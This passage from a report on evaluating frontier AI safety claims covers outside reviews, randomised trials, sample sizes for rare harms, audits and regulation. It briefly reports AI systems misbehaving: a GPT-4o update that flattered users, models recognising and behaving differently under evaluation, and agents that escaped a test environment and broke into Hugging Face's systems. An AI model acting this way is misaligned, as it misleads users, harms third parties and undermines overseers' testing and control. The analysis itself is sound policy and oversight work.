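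METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Readers need both METR's agreement and its criticism to judge the strength of Anthropic's evidence and the danger of the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so the review probably improved the report.

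METR was more positive about a separate report on the risk that the same model would sabotage the company's work. METR read an unredacted version, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented", with some places where more analysis would help. Reviewers with an unredacted copy can judge whether the public version leaves out anything important, which other readers can't.

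Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot between February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR stated that, except where the report says otherwise, it had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. Google's own *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on independent external safety tests.

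Companies don't submit every risk report to outside review. Anthropic published another in August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in a blog commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not requested one. He thought the trust should at least do so next time.

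## How far the public-sector record applies to frontier AI

Police forces, migration offices and welfare agencies have often published figures that did not predict the effect a trial later measured. Frontier AI companies produce their figures under many of the same conditions, so those figures warrant similar caution. This argument is sound for claims about everyday benefits, such as time saved, but less useful for claims about rare disasters, which a trial can't easily settle either.

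### The tools that researchers happened to test

The public-sector record cannot show how often success claims are wrong, because its tools were not chosen at random. An agency has to agree to a trial, and agencies that expect good results are probably more willing to agree. Courts and auditors investigated Robodebt and MiDAS after the schemes had hurt people. The record therefore includes some unusually promising tools and some notorious failures. Some disappointing trials, such as Shreveport's, were also too imprecise to show that the tool failed.

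But much of the argument doesn't depend on how often claims have failed. Before-and-after figures and surveys of time saved would be weak evidence of an effect even if every police tool had worked. The record also shows that the errors can be large, as in the Swiss backtest.

Whether to distrust people with a financial stake depends on experience, and the evidence is mixed. An AI company's stake in a result is a good reason to read its methods closely, but not to discount the result by a fixed amount.

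### What AI companies share with the agencies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains its methods more fully than most success claims do. The company estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations, such as those suggesting psychosis or mania, by 65% in real use. OpenAI had defined a satisfactory reply, trained the model to give such replies and then measured how often it did. This may have made the update look more effective, since school programmes tend to look better on tests their developers wrote.

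The size of the improvement depends on the measure. On OpenAI's automated test of mental health conversations, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%, compared with an estimated 65% in real use. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, the test implies a 61% fall in failures, close to the 65% estimated in real use. Clinicians in the company's own network compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, and found 39% fewer undesired replies in mental health conversations and 52% fewer in those about self-harm.

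All of these figures count outputs. OpenAI doesn't report whether fewer users harmed themselves, and it couldn't easily find out, because hospitals and coroners hold that information.

Companies control most of the other data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorting beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the company's records. In user-submitted feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common over a year. The team couldn't tell whether newer models had caused the increase, because the people sending feedback may have changed.

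The financial stake is far larger in frontier AI than in policing. PredPol's contract with Alhambra was worth $27,500, while Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes AI companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations.

AI companies can also dismiss a study as out of date sooner than Chicago's police did. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At roughly ten weeks per version, a six-month study will describe a model that most people no longer use.

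### Cheap trials with the wrong outcome

AI companies can run trials much more easily than the agencies can. They can give a new version to some users and not to others, log what happens and have results within days, without needing police commanders to agree. They already run such trials, known as A/B tests.

In April 2025 OpenAI launched a harmful update to GPT-4o, partly because the small number of users who tried it in such a test seemed to like it. The company went ahead even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The model turned out to flatter people, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

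The problem with the test was that OpenAI had looked at measures such as thumbs-up ratings and how much people used the model, and people often like flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than average. A trial that counts approval can therefore favour the more harmful model, and adding more users would make the result more precise without correcting this error.

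OpenAI's response also compares well with the public sector's. The company began to withdraw the update within about four days and published an account of its mistake. Australia's government kept raising welfare debts based on averaged income for almost three years after heavy public criticism began.

Choosing an outcome to measure is also harder for a general-purpose tool. A map of likely burglaries should reduce burglary, but a chatbot may write code, explain a tax form and advise on a divorce. A trial with programmers provides little evidence about clinics in Nairobi, so a company that makes claims about many uses needs a trial for each important one.

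An AI model might behave better because someone is testing it, which a crime map can't do. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) mention in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that models are becoming "eval-aware", meaning that they can recognise an evaluation. Good laboratory results may therefore be a poor guide to real use. A randomised trial among ordinary users is less prone to this problem because the model receives ordinary requests in both groups.

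### A harm that affects one user in 10,000

Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 comes to some serious harm each month, and a new safeguard might halve that rate. The methods guide *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard formula for the number of people n that a trial needs in each group. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, it is

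n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00005, n is about 470,000. Even then, the trial would compare roughly 47 harmed users with 24.

No police force could run a trial that large, but a big AI company could. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so the trial's two groups together would make up about 0.1% of them. The number of people needed grows tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer, so for a harm that affects 1 user in a million, each group needs 47 million people.

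The company also has to find the harmed users. Suppose its software detects every real case but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users. The safeguard then reduces the share of flagged users only from 0.110% to 0.105%, and a trial would need nearly 7 million people per group to detect that change. Human reviewers could remove the false flags, which would take little work. In a trial with 470,000 people per group, they would have only about 1,000 flagged cases to read, without knowing which group each came from. They would still make mistakes, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

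Before release, a company often has no failures to count. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a model that passes all 10,000 tests could still fail as often as 3 times in 10,000. At that rate, a million similar requests a day would produce about 300 failures. By the same 5% threshold, ruling out a rate above 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. These limits apply only if the tests resemble real requests and the model behaves the same way in testing and in use.

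Researchers are finding ways to estimate rare failures with fewer tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for some requests, models gave a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts, and presents a method of estimating such rates with 5% of the usual number of samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues predicted how often bad answers would appear in up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

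Finding examples of the behaviour efficiently is still difficult. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), no earlier training method beat a simple baseline that collects real examples and then trains a model to imitate them. These methods also don't solve the problem of a model behaving differently when it recognises a test.

### Claims that a trial can't settle

Trials can show whether a model saves time, reduces mistakes or reduces common harms. The largest companies could also test safeguards against harms as rare as 1 in 10,000, if they can recognise the harm. A trial can't show how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon, because such events are too rare and most of the victims would be outside the trial. Attackers would also spoil the comparison by opening new accounts to try to get the weaker safeguard.

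A single disaster can be very informative. Goyal and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The escape showed that containment had failed, without any need for a comparison group. Outsiders learn about such events from incident reports, and an investigation can establish why they happened. An audit can check whether the safeguards a company describes exist and are switched on.

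These methods depend on the authority of whoever uses them. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, over six days in OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the breach because it requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

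Incident counts are also poor evidence of a trend. A company that monitors its models more closely will find more incidents, so a rising count may reflect better monitoring and a low one may be due to a lack of monitoring.

### What would make a company's own figure credible

A company that wants people to believe its figure should keep a comparison group on the old version. The group can be smaller than half of its users. In the example above, about 330,000 people with the old safeguard would be enough if nine times as many had the new one. If the new safeguard works, about 17 of those 330,000 would come to harm that it would have prevented. That is serious, and for some harms it would be unacceptable. The company should weigh it against the chance that an untested change makes things worse for everyone, as the GPT-4o update did.

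The company should also publish a pre-analysis plan that sets out how it will identify cases and when it will stop the trial. OpenAI warns that its definitions of a bad reply will change, so later figures may not be comparable to earlier ones. It could solve most of this problem by scoring old and new replies with the same definition.

Where possible, the outcome data should come from someone else, as in the Colorado child protection trial and the Swiss refugee trial. An AI company could ask volunteers to let it link their accounts to their medical or employment records. Volunteers may differ from other users, but randomising among the volunteers would still give a fair comparison.

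The company should commit to publishing the result whatever it is. It could also list every test that bears on a claim it makes in public, but not every A/B test, because readers would have to sift through trivial ones such as tests of button colours. Outside researchers should get the raw data, including who was in which group, so that they can rerun the analysis and check a random sample of the cases. With these precautions, the company could help to run the trial, as GeoMatch's developers did.

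### What laws and proposals require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, who can follow a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies to only a few companies. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign to keep monitoring a model's risks after release and take account of serious incidents. They must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it.

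According to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code also requires outside evaluations unless a company can't appoint a qualified evaluator or shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Evaluators are supposed to get "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't clarify what that means in practice (*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). The chapter deals with large-scale risks, so a company can follow all of it and still advertise time savings based on a survey.

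American proposals also concentrate on danger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, by which time a model updated as often as GPT-4o would have changed about seven times. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both it and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations to do the testing, and the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. OpenAI supports outside reviews, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

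Government evaluators may have their own conflicts of interest. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants to promote American AI, or to punish a particular company, could pressure them.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. A company could keep the pledge without anyone publishing audit findings.

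Auditors also need to know what to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. That would be valuable, but a company can follow its procedures perfectly even if they don't work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. An audit of practices should therefore include some direct tests of whether the safeguards work.

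### Privacy, secrecy and speed

Companies object that outside access would expose private conversations. This is a good reason not to hand over millions of transcripts, but researchers can often work without them. Sharma and colleagues used software that grouped and summarised conversations, and viewed no user data without permission. Outsiders could write the analysis, have the company run it and receive only the totals, as Lighthouse Reports did with Amsterdam's welfare model. They would still need some real conversations, which users could volunteer, to check that the software classifies them correctly.

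Anthropic and OpenAI also fear that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals, according to Reuters. The proposed remedies include having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The monitoring could make evaluators more cautious and staff less willing to talk to them, and the ban would make it harder to compare companies.

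How much confidential information an evaluator needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits and found that access to a model's internal workings was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in false answers. Extra test questions and computing power mattered more than this access for measuring unfair treatment of different groups. They used small models for both tasks, so the balance may differ for frontier systems. A trial of whether a product saves time needs even less access, because the evaluator only has to know who had the product and how long their work took.

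Control over publication is a bigger threat to independence. Anthropic's chief executive said in September 2026 that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. Yet both companies wanted strict control in early October, according to people who spoke to Reuters. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, while it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

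Removing a password or a weapon recipe from a published report is reasonable. But Reuters notes that readers may need some of what a company regards as a trade secret to judge a risk. A company shouldn't decide such disputes alone, so the contract could name an outside arbiter who reads the full report and rules on each cut.

The companies' weakest objection to trials is that they take too long. A large company can recruit enough users in a day, so the length of a trial depends mainly on how soon the outcome can be measured. A clinic trial can follow patients for two weeks, while effects on someone's career may take years to appear, and the model may be replaced several times before then. For slow outcomes, the company could randomise access to whatever version is current and measure the effect of the product as it changes. A trial also doesn't have to delay a launch for most people. If a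 company with 800 million users held back an update from 330,000 of them, about 1 user in 2,400 would have to wait.
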